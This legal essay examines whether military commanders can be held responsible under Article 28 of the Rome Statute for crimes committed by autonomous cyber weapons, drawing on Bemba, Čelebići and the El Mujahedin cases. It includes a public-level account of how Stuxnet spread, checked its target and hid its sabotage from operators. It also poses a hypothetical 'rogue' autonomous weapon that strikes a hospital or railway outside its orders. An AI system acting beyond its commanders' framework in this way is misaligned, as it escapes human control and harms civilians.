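# Effective control over autonomous cyber weapons: misapplied orders, disobedience and delegated targeting

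## Command responsibility and autonomous cyber weapons

Command responsibility is a doctrine of international criminal law that makes a military commander criminally liable when forces under the commander's effective control commit crimes and the commander fails to prevent or repress them, or to submit the matter to the competent authorities. Effective control means the material ability to take these measures. The commander need not have committed, ordered or wanted the crimes. War crimes tribunals developed the doctrine, particularly after the Second World War, and the statutes of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda codified it in the 1990s. The most important version today is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC).

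The doctrine of command responsibility developed around human commanders and human soldiers. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) asked whether it can also apply when the commander's subordinate is software. They wrote the article for a project on autonomous cyber capabilities at the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, and it later became a chapter in the project's book, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*. In the book's introduction, Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) complained that lawyers had discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately, and that the intergovernmental expert group on autonomous weapons had avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon altogether.

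### Scripted and adaptive weapons

A cyber weapon is software for attacking computer systems. It may affect only the computer, as when it deletes a database, or also the machinery that the computer runs. An autonomous cyber weapon selects or engages targets after launch without a human approving each action.

Autonomous software can still be under human control. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) treats autonomy as a form of control that people exercise in advance. They set the goal and write the code, and the software then runs without real-time direction. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and one function of a program may have it while another does not.

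Buchan and Tsagourias place cyber weapons on a continuum of autonomy. At the low end, a weapon follows preset algorithms in scenarios its programmers foresaw, or acts only when a human authorises or supervises it. At the high end, a weapon learns and adapts as it looks for targets in a complex, changing environment, and has no contact with a human once launched.

That description of the high end combines adaptability with being out of contact, but a weapon can have either property without the other. A program may adapt a great deal while its owners watch every move. Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, is an early example of adaptive software. With no human intervention during the contest, it found flaws in its own software and in its rivals', decided which of its own to patch, and chose which teams to attack and how. Mayhem was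 never a weapon of war. Stuxnet, the best-known cyber weapon, was by contrast heavily scripted and, at its target, out of its operators' reach.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010, when it had existed for at least a year. The United States and Israel reportedly made it. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where centrifuges spin at high speed to separate uranium isotopes. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers control the frequency converters that set the speed of the centrifuge motors.

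Most of this account comes from Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, last revised in February 2011. The plant at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so between June 2009 and May 2010 the attackers infected computers at five organisations with a presence in Iran, and the worm spread from there. It copied itself onto USB drives and crossed local networks through shared folders and a flaw in the Windows print service. It also inserted itself into the project files of Step 7, the Siemens program engineers use to write code for the controllers, so that opening an infected project ran the worm. In all, it exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched.

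By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, some 60 per cent of them in Iran. The count covers only machines that could contact the worm's command servers over the internet, so it leaves out closed networks like those the attackers wanted to enter.

The malware installed the code that did the damage at Natanz on only one type of Siemens controller, the 6ES7-315-2, and only after checking the controller's configuration data. The data had to show a particular communications module and at least 33 frequency converters from either of two manufacturers, Vacon in Finland or Fararo Paya in Tehran. If an infected computer had no such controller attached, this code had no target.

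Once inside a matching controller, the code recorded the converters' frequency for about 13 days, until it had enough readings in the expected band of 807 to 1,210 hertz. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for roughly 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. After about 27 more days of recording, it cut the frequency to 2 hertz for some 50 minutes, set it to 1,064 hertz, and began the cycle again. These figures are for the Vacon converters. Stuxnet concealed its changes, so engineers who inspected the controller would have found no foreign code. Buchan and Tsagourias add that it showed the plant's operators old sensor readings from normal operation. Haataja estimates that it damaged about 1,000 centrifuges.

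Infected computers with an internet connection reported to command servers, through which Stuxnet's makers could send new code. But the computers that engineers use to program controllers are often not connected to any outside network, and at Natanz commands from those servers could not get in. The makers therefore built every function needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. The worm could also pass updates between infected machines on the same local network. Someone could in principle have carried a corrected copy into the plant and let it spread, but this would be a slow and uncertain way to stop a weapon that was already doing the wrong thing.

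The worm's design also determined how far it spread. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues described an earlier version that spread only through Step 7 project files and was meant to close valves in the plant. Later versions spread more widely and caused tens of thousands of infections outside Iran. Even a weapon that nobody can contact after launch is subject to the limits its makers set beforehand. Stuxnet's makers tightly limited what it would sabotage but put only loose limits on where it could spread.

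Stuxnet's makers did not use it in an armed conflict, as Buchan and Tsagourias note. War crimes can occur only in connection with an armed conflict, as Chatham House's *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (2026) makes clear. Stuxnet is therefore useful as an engineering example, but not as a precedent for a war crimes case against the people who launched it.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

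International humanitarian law (IHL) governs what the parties to an armed conflict may do to each other and to civilians. Several of its rules, and the war crimes based on them, apply only to an "attack". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, a definition that fits bombing more easily than cyber operations.

Under the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), a cyber operation can be an attack if its actual or potential effects, direct or indirect, include death, injury or physical damage to objects. Destroying centrifuges in wartime would meet that test, as would shutting down a hospital's computers where patients could die as a result.

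Experts disagree about whether a cyber operation counts as an attack if it stops a server from working but injures nobody and breaks nothing. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor declined to take a position on this in the draft. It also left open whether data can count as an "object", which would make wiping a pensions database an attack on a civilian object. Both unresolved questions affect how many wrongful cyber operations could reach a criminal court. They matter less when the target is a hospital, because loss of function there can easily lead to loss of life.

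### Why the commander is seldom a perpetrator

If an autonomous cyber weapon disables a hospital's network during a war and patients die, the weapon itself cannot be prosecuted, because only natural persons can commit crimes under the Rome Statute. Chatham House describes AI as a tool in the hands of developers, programmers, operators and commanders. The obvious defendant is the commander who launched the weapon.

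To convict the commander as a perpetrator, the prosecution must prove mens rea, the mental element of the crime. Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge by default. For a consequence such as civilian deaths, the commander must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have read "would occur" as virtual certainty. Knowingly taking a risk is not enough, because the default rule does not cover recklessness.

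Some commanders will meet this standard. One who aims the weapon at civilians is a perpetrator, whatever the technology. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a conviction may also be possible where the weapon operates in a well-defined environment against fixed, pre-planned targets. They doubt that one is possible where the weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a network that keeps changing. A commander who sent such a weapon against a military target neither intended the strike on the hospital nor knew it would happen. Accomplice liability also requires intent or knowledge, so it fails too.

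The ICC Office of the Prosecutor offered little guidance on this issue. Its draft policy mentions autonomous AI tools that have effects their designers and users neither intended nor foresaw, but refers such cases to the ordinary rules on mens rea and on mistakes of fact and law. The Office issued its final policy on 3 December 2025. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the final version recognises the need to understand how autonomous AI systems affect responsibility.

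A commander could still be liable in some cases, however. In the same draft, the Office took the view that an indiscriminate cyber attack, such as the intentional use of a destructive worm that spreads through many kinds of system without distinction, may amount to an intentional attack on civilians. On this view, a commander could be liable for releasing a weapon that nobody could have aimed, but is much less likely to be liable for launching a carefully limited weapon that then mistakes one set of servers for another.

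### What Article 28 requires

This is why scholars turn to command responsibility, which can reach a commander who had no intent and no actual knowledge. For a military commander, Article 28 comes down to five things that the prosecution must prove:

1. The commander had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces in question. Courts look at a range of practical factors here, such as the power to issue orders and have them obeyed.
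2. Those forces committed a crime within the ICC's jurisdiction. Lawyers call this the underlying crime.
3. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crime or were about to. "Should have known" is a standard of negligence, and far easier to meet than intent.
4. The commander failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power to prevent or repress the crime, or to submit the matter to the competent authorities.
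5. The crime was a result of the commander's failure to exercise control properly.

Lawyers disagree about what such a commander is guilty of. The wording of Article 28 makes the commander responsible "for" the subordinates' crimes. A trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held instead in *Halilović* (2005) that commanders are responsible for their own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of the subordinates' crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the second reading, and much of their argument about weapons depends on it.

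Some uses of the doctrine in cyber warfare are uncontroversial, such as when soldiers in a cyber unit commit war crimes with an autonomous weapon and their commander knows and does nothing. In that case, the soldiers are the subordinates and the weapon is their instrument. Buchan and Tsagourias make the more ambitious argument that the weapon itself can take the soldier's place, because it too operates inside an organised system of command that limits its decisions. There are serious objections to treating a tool as a subordinate. Even if the analogy is accepted, it is difficult to use the comparison with soldiers to determine when a commander controls the weapon.

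### One order, four versions

An example shows the difficulty. In a war between two states, a commander gives an order to disable an enemy brigade's logistics servers, which track its fuel, ammunition and spare parts. The order specifies the kind of server, the network it is on and the hours in which to act. It can then play out in four ways.

- **Version A.** The commander gives the order to a human operator, who understands it perfectly well and refuses. This is disobedience.
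- **Version B.** The commander gives the task to an autonomous cyber weapon. The weapon finds a group of servers, classifies them as the brigade's and shuts them down. They belong to a hospital. This is a misapplied order: the weapon acted on the instruction and carried it out wrongly because of how it processed the information it had.
- **Version C.** The weapon finds several servers that fit the description and disables some of them. Nobody named those particular machines, but each falls within the commander's instructions. This is selection within limits.
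- **Version D.** The weapon attacks something that has nothing to do with the order, such as a railway's ticketing system, in pursuit of a goal outside the commander's framework. Buchan and Tsagourias call this a rogue weapon.

In versions A, B and D, the commander gave an order and did not get what he or she asked for, but these are not all the same loss of control. The operator in version A made a decision about the order itself, while the weapon in version B was still executing its order when it hit the hospital. Version C went as planned, although the commander could not have said beforehand which machines would go down.

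Responsibility under Article 28 depends on whether the commander had the material ability to prevent or repress the crime. The open questions are whether a commander still has that ability when a weapon misapplies an order, and whether that case should be treated like an operator refusing an order, a weapon selecting targets within its limits, or a weapon exceeding them.

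## What effective control means and how courts test for it

The phrase "material ability" comes from the Čelebići case, which the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal decided in February 2001. Čelebići was a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards murdered, tortured and raped Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, argued on appeal that he lacked the authority of a properly appointed commander. The judges upheld his conviction, holding that responsibility depends on whether a superior could in practice prevent or punish the crimes, wherever that power came from. Another of the accused, Zejnil Delalić, had coordinated Bosnian forces in the area, and the prosecution argued that substantial influence over the perpetrators should be enough to convict him. The judges disagreed and upheld his acquittal.

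Fifteen years later, ICC trial judges adopted both rulings in *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2016), the court's first conviction for command responsibility. They defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them to the competent authorities. They held that anything less, including substantial influence, is insufficient.

"Material" here means practical. A commander who can in fact have a soldier locked up has the ability even if he has no legal power to arrest him, but a commander whose powers exist only on paper does not. Influence alone is not enough. Soldiers may hold their fire because a retired general they respect asks them to, but if they ignore him he cannot discipline them, recall them or open an investigation. Article 28 punishes people for failing to use their power over their forces, and he has no such power.

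A commander must be able to do at least one of three things, which are to prevent the crimes, to repress them or to submit the matter to the authorities. The commander must also be senior to the perpetrators in some formal or informal hierarchy. Without this second requirement, the ability to report a crime would cover almost anyone, including a journalist or an army cook.

### Formal rank, actual power and shared control

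Article 28 covers both de jure commanders, who hold a formal appointment, and de facto commanders, who command without one. It requires the same degree of control for both. It applies at every level, from the head of an army to the leader of a few men. It can also apply when there are other officers between the commander and the soldiers, provided the commander still has effective control over those soldiers. Prosecutors can identify the soldiers by unit instead of by name, as long as this is precise enough to show that they were the commander's subordinates.

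Formal rank still has some value as evidence, though less than the Čelebići judges suggested. They wrote that a court may presume that formal power brings effective control unless someone proves the contrary, which looks like a rebuttable presumption against the accused. In 2008, appeal judges at the same tribunal backed away from this in *Hadžihasanović and Kubura* and in *Orić*. They treated formal authority as only some evidence of control and left the burden of proof on the prosecution. The ICC trial judges cited both cases and agreed that a formal appointment is neither necessary nor sufficient for effective control, but may indicate it. A general tried at the ICC therefore does not have to prove that his rank gave him no effective control.

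Control also does not have to be exclusive. Bemba's lawyers argued that his troops had come under the authority of the foreign government they were helping, so he could not have controlled them. The trial judges replied that two or more superiors can have effective control over the same forces at once. They distinguished this from "unity of command", the military principle that each unit should have one commander at a time. That principle concerns how to run an army properly, whereas a criminal court has to determine who could have stopped or punished the crimes. However, joining the same operation does not by itself put a unit under a commander's control.

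### The factors for and against control

Whether a commander had effective control depends on the facts. The trial judges in Bemba listed ten factors that may indicate it, which they took from earlier judgments, mostly of the tribunals for Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone. The table keeps the judges' numbering but groups the factors by what they are evidence of.

| Evidence of | Factors |
|---|---|
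| Place in the hierarchy | (i) the commander's official position and actual tasks; (iv) the capacity to move units under a different command or change the command structure |
| Power over operations | (ii) the power to issue orders, including orders to fight; (iii) the capacity to ensure compliance, including whether the forces actually followed orders; (vi) the authority to send forces into hostilities and withdraw them at any moment |
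| Power over personnel | (v) the power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members of the forces, and to initiate investigations |
| Power over resources | (vii) independent access to, and control over, the means to wage war, such as weapons and communication equipment; (viii) control over finances |
| Standing as a leader | (ix) the capacity to represent the forces in negotiations or deal with outsiders; (x) whether the commander represents the movement's ideology and has a public profile |

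Some of these factors are stronger evidence of effective control than others. Powers over operations and personnel bear directly on whether someone can prevent or punish a crime. Control of money and weapons is less direct evidence, although soldiers may well obey the person who can cut off their pay. Public profile is weaker still, because a figurehead can make speeches for a movement he cannot discipline.

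For the factors on weapons, finances and ideology, the judges relied partly on a judgment of the Special Court for Sierra Leone about a military junta, the Armed Forces Revolutionary Council. The Sierra Leone court wrote its list for conflicts involving irregular armies and rebel groups. Such groups may lack a clear system of ranks or working military courts, so it makes sense to ask who pays the fighters and who speaks for them. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, by two ICC appeal judges, later pointed out that the Sierra Leone court still kept the traditional indicators central, such as the power to issue and enforce orders.

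The trial judges in Bemba also gave three factors that point the other way:

- a different authority has exclusive control over the forces;
- the forces disregard or do not comply with the accused's orders or instructions;
- the chain of command is weak or malfunctioning.

The judges wrote that these factors "may indicate" a lack of effective control, and introduced them with "such as". The factors are therefore examples of evidence, and none of them proves that a commander lacked control. The ten positive factors are also only evidence, so a prosecutor cannot prove control simply by counting them. Quoting the Yugoslavia tribunal, the judges called the indicators of control "more a matter of evidence than of substantive law".

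Because control need not be exclusive, evidence that another superior had authority over the same forces does not help the accused much unless it shows that the accused had none.

Non-compliance appears on both sides, because the third positive factor is whether the forces followed orders. Troops who ignore an order give a court some reason to doubt their commander's control. But the commander may still be able to arrest them the next day, and the case law on disobedient troops depends largely on whether the commander could take such steps. In version A of the order to disable the logistics servers, the operator's refusal is evidence against control, but the commander may be able to discipline the operator or give the task to someone else.

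The misapplied order in version B is harder to classify. "Disregard" suggests a subordinate who knows about an order and sets it aside, while "non-compliance" could describe any failure to do what the order required. The trial judges had no reason to choose between these readings because all of Bemba's soldiers were human.

### What the trial judges found about Bemba

Bemba was president of the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), a Congolese political movement, and commander-in-chief of its armed wing. In October 2002 Ange-Félix Patassé, the president of the neighbouring Central African Republic, asked him for help against rebels under General François Bozizé. Bemba sent troops, eventually about 1,500. The trial judges found that, over a period of four and a half months, these soldiers murdered and raped civilians and pillaged their property. Bemba spent most of that time at his headquarters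 in Gbadolite, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The judges first considered Bemba's power over the MLC as a whole. He had the final say on decisions, controlled the funding, and could appoint, promote and dismiss. He could set up inquiries and courts-martial, and he could and did give operational orders. *Trial Judgment in the Case of the Prosecutor V. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo*, Scozia's set of extracts for the Red Cross's online casebook, includes a finding that he generally left the manoeuvres of particular units to others. The judges still found that he had effective control.

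Power at home was not enough, however. The defence insisted, and the judges agreed, that the prosecution had to prove control over the particular troops in the Central African Republic. The judges found that it had:

- Bemba ordered the deployment and, in consultation with his general staff, chose the units and commanders.
- He stayed in regular, direct contact with senior officers in the field and received detailed operational and intelligence reports.
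- The MLC hierarchy, which he controlled, kept supplying the troops with equipment and logistical support.
- He continued to represent the troops externally, for example in talks with the United Nations representative in the country.
- He kept primary disciplinary authority over them and used such powers on at least four occasions.
- He could order the troops to withdraw, and when he did so in March 2003 they left.

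The troops also cooperated with the local authorities, but this did not displace Bemba's authority. The judges thought such cooperation natural for a foreign force that did not know the terrain or the enemy. Bemba sent operational orders to the troops there, although the judges did not regard this as decisive.

The findings on discipline and withdrawal come closest to the legal test. The judges considered it irrelevant how often Bemba had used his disciplinary powers, since nothing showed that he had lost them. The withdrawal is perhaps the strongest evidence, because a commander who can withdraw all his troops can also end their crimes abroad.

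### The 2018 acquittal

On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. In the ICC's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the majority did not base the result on a lack of effective control. They held that some of the criminal acts behind the conviction lay outside the charges, and discontinued the proceedings on those acts. On the rest, they held that the trial judges had gone wrong in finding that Bemba failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. They identified seven errors:

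1. The trial judges did not properly appreciate how hard it is for a remote commander to investigate and prosecute troops in a foreign country.
2. They did not address Bemba's argument that he had written to the Central African authorities about the allegations.
3. They treated his wish to protect the MLC's reputation as a sign that his measures were not genuine.
4. They blamed him for the shortcomings of the inquiries he had set up, without establishing that he knew about these and could have corrected them.
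5. They found, without citing evidence, that he had failed to empower other MLC officials to investigate.
6. They gave no approximate number of crimes, which made it difficult to assess whether his response was proportionate.
7. They faulted him for not redeploying troops away from civilians, although he had received no proper notice of that allegation.

All seven errors concern the judges' assessment of Bemba's response to the crimes. The majority said they had "concerns" about the trial findings on his effective control, but chose neither to confirm nor to overturn them. The definition of effective control survived the appeal, since the majority used the material-ability standard themselves. In their view, how much a commander has to do depends on his or her material ability, because it would be wrong to blame anyone for not doing what they had no power to do.

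The majority accepted that the difficulties Bemba faced as a distant commander had not completely removed his ability to investigate. In their judgment, those difficulties affected how much the court could expect of him but did not determine whether he had control. A commander may thus have enough control to come within Article 28 and still escape conviction because that control was limited. The same could be true of someone who can reach a cyber weapon only slowly or through other people.

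The judges also disagreed about senior commanders. In *Separate opinion*, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, two members of the majority, argued that no senior commander can effectively control hundreds or thousands of individual soldiers. In their view, the primary duty to prevent and repress crimes therefore falls on the immediate commander, such as the head of a platoon, and a senior commander's fault, if any, lies in failing to supervise the officers below. This is hard to reconcile with the trial judges' view that intermediate officers are immaterial. But it is the opinion of two of the five judges, and the majority judgment does not adopt it.

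Monageng and Hofmański, who would have upheld the conviction, examined the control test and found no legal error. Bemba had argued that a "checklist" of traditional criteria might not suit troops operating across borders. The two judges noted that he had not challenged the definition itself or suggested better factors, and that courts already weigh a commander's remoteness among other facts.

They also pointed out that the Special Court for Sierra Leone had applied the traditional criteria across a border, in the trial of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. Its judges found that Taylor had substantial influence over rebel leaders in Sierra Leone but not effective control over their forces. They therefore did not find him liable under command responsibility, but convicted him on other grounds.

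Commentators have criticized the appeal ruling. Sadat (2019), in *Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo*, wrote that the separate opinions had caused considerable confusion about the state of ICC law. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* objected that the ruling appeared to lighten the burden on commanders and eroded the foundations of the doctrine.

The confusion affects some parts of the law more than others. The material-ability definition has the strongest support, since trial judges, majority and dissenters all used it. The list of factors has less authority because it is one trial chamber's summary of earlier cases. The appeal majority left it alone, and the Rome Statute allows ICC judges to follow the court's earlier decisions but doesn't require them to. The finding against Bemba is the weakest precedent because three appeal judges had doubts about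 it. Anyone who cites it to show that a distant leader controls troops he can reach by radio and court-martial has to acknowledge those doubts.

### When the commander must have control

A commander must have effective control at the right time. The knowledge requirement in Article 28 refers to crimes that the forces "were committing or about to commit". The trial judges in Bemba asked whether the commander had control "at the relevant time", and found that he had it throughout the operation.

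Other rulings are more explicit. In *Kunarac* (2001), the Yugoslavia tribunal held that if soldiers served under someone only temporarily, there must be proof that this person controlled them when they committed the crimes. In 2003 its appeal judges held in *Hadžihasanović*, by three votes to two, that a new commander is not liable for crimes that subordinates committed before he took over, even if he learns about the crimes and could punish the perpetrators. The ICC's pre-trial judges similarly held in Bemba's case in 2009 that a commander must have control at least when the crimes are about to be committed.

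The wording of Article 28 supports them, since crimes can hardly result from a failure of control by someone who was not yet in command.

The timing of control seldom causes difficulty with soldiers, because a commander who controls them in the morning will usually still control them in the afternoon. With a cyber weapon, the commander may have complete control until launch and none an hour later, when the weapon reaches a hospital's servers. Whether the commander had effective control at the relevant time may then depend on how long before the attack a crime counts as "about to" happen.

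### Other kinds of control

**A State's control over an armed group.** International lawyers also use "effective control" when they ask whether a State is responsible for what an armed group does. The main authority is the 1986 Nicaragua case, in which the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for violations by the contra rebels. The Court required proof that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the violations took place. Financing, training and equipping the contras and helping to select their targets were not enough.

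That test determines a State's responsibility, not a person's guilt, and is based on control over operations. Under Article 28, the prosecution must prove that the commander had power over the people who committed the crimes, and a commander can have that power without directing the operation.

The Yugoslavia tribunal later developed a looser standard, "overall control", in *Tadić* (1999). The trial judges in *Bemba* applied it to decide whether Chad's support for Bozizé's rebels had made the war international. They decided it had not, because although Chad had provided some troops, arms and vehicles, there was no evidence that it had helped to organise, coordinate or plan the rebels' military actions. The judges assessed Bemba's control over his own soldiers separately, using a different test.

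ICC judges use the idea of **control over the crime** to separate perpetrators from accomplices. Perpetrators control whether and how the crime happens, for example because their part in a joint plan is so essential that the crime would fail without it. A commander can be liable under Article 28 without playing any such part.

The prosecution first charged Bemba as a co-perpetrator. In March 2009 the pre-trial judges thought the evidence pointed to a different form of liability and invited the prosecution to consider command responsibility. Three months later they sent him to trial on that basis alone.

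**Meaningful human control** is a phrase from the diplomatic and ethical debate about autonomous weapons. It has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally want people to understand a weapon well enough, and keep enough say over its use, to make the legal and moral judgements that an attack requires. It is a proposed standard for designing and using weapons, whereas effective control is something a prosecutor must prove about a particular person after a crime.

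A commander can have effective control over a soldier even if nobody can steer the weapon the soldier launches. Meaningful human control concerns the weapon itself, so an operator who carefully approves each strike may have it without having authority over any soldiers.

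## What a subordinate's disobedience shows about control

Disobedience means deciding not to follow an order that one has received and understood. A soldier can disobey by openly refusing an officer's order or by agreeing to it and then choosing to do nothing.

An order can also fail without any disobedience. A soldier who misunderstands it may do the wrong thing while trying to obey, and one whose radio is broken may be willing to obey but unable to. Soldiers can also commit crimes that no specific order covered, such as robbing a house they were told nothing about. The robbery will normally breach a general standing order to respect the laws of war, but that is weaker evidence of a loss of control than defying a commander who has just said "stop".

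The operator's refusal in version A is disobedience but not a war crime, so Article 28 does not yet apply. Suppose that the next day the same operator, acting alone, shuts down a hospital's network and patients die. At trial, the commander argues that nobody could control an operator who ignores orders.

The judges would ask what the commander could have done overnight. A commander who could have cancelled the operator's access to the unit's systems, or replaced the operator, was able to prevent the crime. The power to have the operator arrested afterwards would also be enough to show effective control. The operator's refusal helps the defence only if it was part of a wider breakdown in which the commander had none of these powers.

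### Why disobedience cannot settle the question

Commanders can fairly cite disobedience as evidence that they lacked control, since people who ignore orders are harder to control, but courts cannot treat it as proof in every case. A commander who orders a crime that the troops then commit is liable for ordering it under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, so the prosecution has little need for the doctrine of command responsibility. The doctrine matters most when troops kill or loot against orders, or without any. If every such act proved that the commander lacked control, courts would have to acquit in the cases the doctrine exists to cover.

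Courts avoid this result by treating disobedience as evidence and looking at what the commander could still do. Enver Hadžihasanović commanded the 3rd Corps of the Bosnian army until November 1993. In spring 1993, his soldiers mistreated prisoners at a music school in Zenica. He argued that he had taken steps to ensure that his troops treated civilians and prisoners lawfully. The trial judges found that he had reason to know of the mistreatment from 8 May and made no genuine effort to investigate it properly, although an investigation would have enabled him to identify the culprits. The appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) upheld that finding in April 2008. He could have punished the soldiers even though they had acted against his declared policy.

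Effective control does not have to be complete. Ildéphonse Nizeyimana, a captain at a military school in Rwanda, was tried for crimes its soldiers committed during the 1994 genocide. Extracts from the 2014 appeal judgment, collected by the Case Matrix Network, show that the trial judges did not think he could prevent or punish every crime by everyone at the school at all times. They therefore looked at each incident separately and found that he had control in some of them. For killings connected with one roadblock, the evidence included the soldiers' fear of what would happen if they disobeyed him. The appeal judges approved this approach.

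How often the troops disobeyed also matters, though no court has fixed a number of refusals at which control ends. One refusal by troops who usually obey shows little, but troops who obey only when they choose to would probably treat an order to stop killing prisoners the same way. Even then, a court has to consider whether the commander could discipline, replace or withdraw them.

### The El Mujahedin detachment in 1993

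The El Mujahedin detachment was a unit of foreign and Bosnian Muslim volunteers who fought alongside the Bosnian army. In 2008, less than five months apart, ICTY judges decided two cases about whether the army's commanders had effective control over it. The judges in one case found that the commanders did not have effective control in 1993, while a majority in the other found that they did in 1995.

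The army officially created the detachment on 13 August 1993, as part of Hadžihasanović's corps. That October, its members abducted civilians and held five of them in a camp at Orašac, where they mistreated the captives and killed one, Dragan Popović. The trial judges convicted Hadžihasanović of failing to prevent these crimes. In the same judgment that upheld the music school finding, the ICTY appeal judges reversed this conviction because he had no effective control over the detachment.

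There was some evidence that the detachment obeyed orders. On 6 September the corps ordered it to serve under another army formation, and the detachment did so. It fought in several operations that autumn within a framework set by the army. In October its representatives told a different commander that they were ready to fight for him but believed they needed an order from the corps.

There was also plenty of evidence that the detachment was independent. It had refused a similar order on 28 August. It reserved the right to decide whether to fight, and commanders had to send negotiators to find out whether it would. It lived in its own camp and sometimes left the battlefield without reporting what had happened. One brigade commander testified that its fighters ignored the agreed plan during an operation, and that he lost 16 dead and 78 wounded that day.

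The appeal judges accepted that the detachment had fought within the army's framework, but did not think this proved that Hadžihasanović could prevent or punish its crimes. Allies can also fight together under an agreed plan. The trial judges had described the fighters' relationship with the corps before August as cooperation, and the appeal judges saw no proof that it had since become anything more. They considered the order of 6 September an attempt to gain control of the detachment, and did not think the detachment's obedience that time showed that the attempt had succeeded.

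The abductions were stronger evidence. Hadžihasanović's deputy, Mehmed Alagić, had explicitly warned the detachment against them, but on 15 October its members seized six Croat civilians. The army threatened to attack the detachment unless it released them. The detachment responded by abducting five more people on 19 October. Alagić ordered their release the next day, and on 21 October Popović was killed. One hostage went free soon afterwards, but the trial judges attributed this to pressure from Muslim clerics. The last did not get out until 7 December. The detachment also abducted one of the corps's own soldiers for drinking alcohol. His brigade got him back by sending a threat of attack through the mufti of Travnik.

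The appeal judges reasoned that a commander would not need negotiators, clerics and international organisations to get hostages back from real subordinates. The trial judges had found that only direct force could free the hostages, and had blamed Hadžihasanović for not using it. The appeal judges took the need for an assault as evidence that he lacked effective control over the fighters. The fighters had automatic rifles and rocket launchers, so a rescue would have been like attacking an enemy force.

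They did not say that a commander who has to use force has no control. Force against criminal subordinates may be lawful and may even show that a commander can stop them. Another Bosnian general, Vahid Karavelić, had attacked some of his own troops in late 1993. But a police operation against a few unruly soldiers is different from a battle with an entire armed camp.

The appeal judges also rejected two less direct arguments for control. The trial judges had found that nobody else had authority over the detachment, but this would not prove that Hadžihasanović did. The trial judges had also stressed that the army chose to use the detachment and benefited from it. The appeal judges thought this might create some other form of responsibility, but it did not show that he could prevent or punish the detachment's crimes.

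### The same detachment in 1995

Rasim Delić became commander of the Bosnian army in June 1993. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Rasim Delić* (2008), the trial judges held that he was not responsible for the killing of at least 24 Bosnian Croats at Bikoši on the day of his appointment. The detachment did not yet exist, and the prosecution had not proved that the killers were subordinate to the army. Delić also took up his post only that evening, after the killings.

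Two of the three judges found that Delić had effective control over the detachment when its members committed crimes against prisoners between July and September 1995. The third, Bakone Justice Moloto, dissented.

The detachment was by then one of the army's main assault units. On the orders of the 35th Division, it helped lead the capture of the Podsjelovo ridge in May 1995 and took the Paljenik heights in September. There was evidence that it never went into combat without the army's authorisation. In December, after the peace agreement, Delić ordered it to disband, and it did after some initial resistance.

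Its record of disobedience was also long:

- In November 1994 it objected to an attack because the trees had lost their leaves. To avoid a quarrel with its superiors, it carried out a fake attack instead.
- In March 1995 it said it was not ready for an operation on the Vlašić plateau, and the corps commander cancelled his order.
- It refused to hand over a captured tank to the corps's tank company.
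- When the corps demanded accurate membership records, it supplied lists that consisted mostly of nicknames.
- In July and September 1995 it kept prisoners at its own camp for weeks, although its orders were to deliver them to the army.

The two judges in the majority did not think the detachment's refusals to fight created a reasonable doubt about control. The detachment had usually explained its reasons, its superiors had accepted them without punishing anyone, and it generally carried out the attacks later. The judges also found that discussion between superior and subordinate units was a normal part of planning in the Bosnian army. They considered the army's ability to govern the detachment's part in the fighting central to the question of control.

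The prisoners were a harder issue because the detachment had disobeyed orders on the matter that led to the crimes. It also restricted the army's access to the prisoners. One security officer received permission for a short interview in July but left when a fighter threatened him. Several witnesses said that any attempt to discipline the detachment would have led to violent conflict, but the majority replied that nobody had tried.

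The majority convicted Delić only of failing to prevent and punish cruel treatment in July and August 1995, as IWPR's *Ex-Bosnian Army Chief Gets Prison Term* reported. He received three years in prison. His lawyers argued on appeal that he had never controlled the fighters, according to IWPR's *Delic Defence Appeals Conviction*. He died in 2010 before the appeal judges could rule, so they never reviewed the majority's reasoning.

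### Why the judges disagreed

The two decisions are partly consistent, because they concern events nearly two years apart. The majority in Delić's case found that command throughout the army had improved greatly in that time. The detachment could have been an ally of the army in 1993 and a subordinate unit in 1995.

But the judges also drew different conclusions from similar behaviour. The appeal judges in Hadžihasanović's case saw the need to negotiate with the detachment as a sign of its independence, while the majority in Delić's case saw negotiation as part of ordinary military planning. The appeal judges gave limited weight to obedience in battle, but the majority relied heavily on it. When discipline would require force, the appeal judges inferred that there was no control, whereas the majority blamed the army for not trying to impose any.

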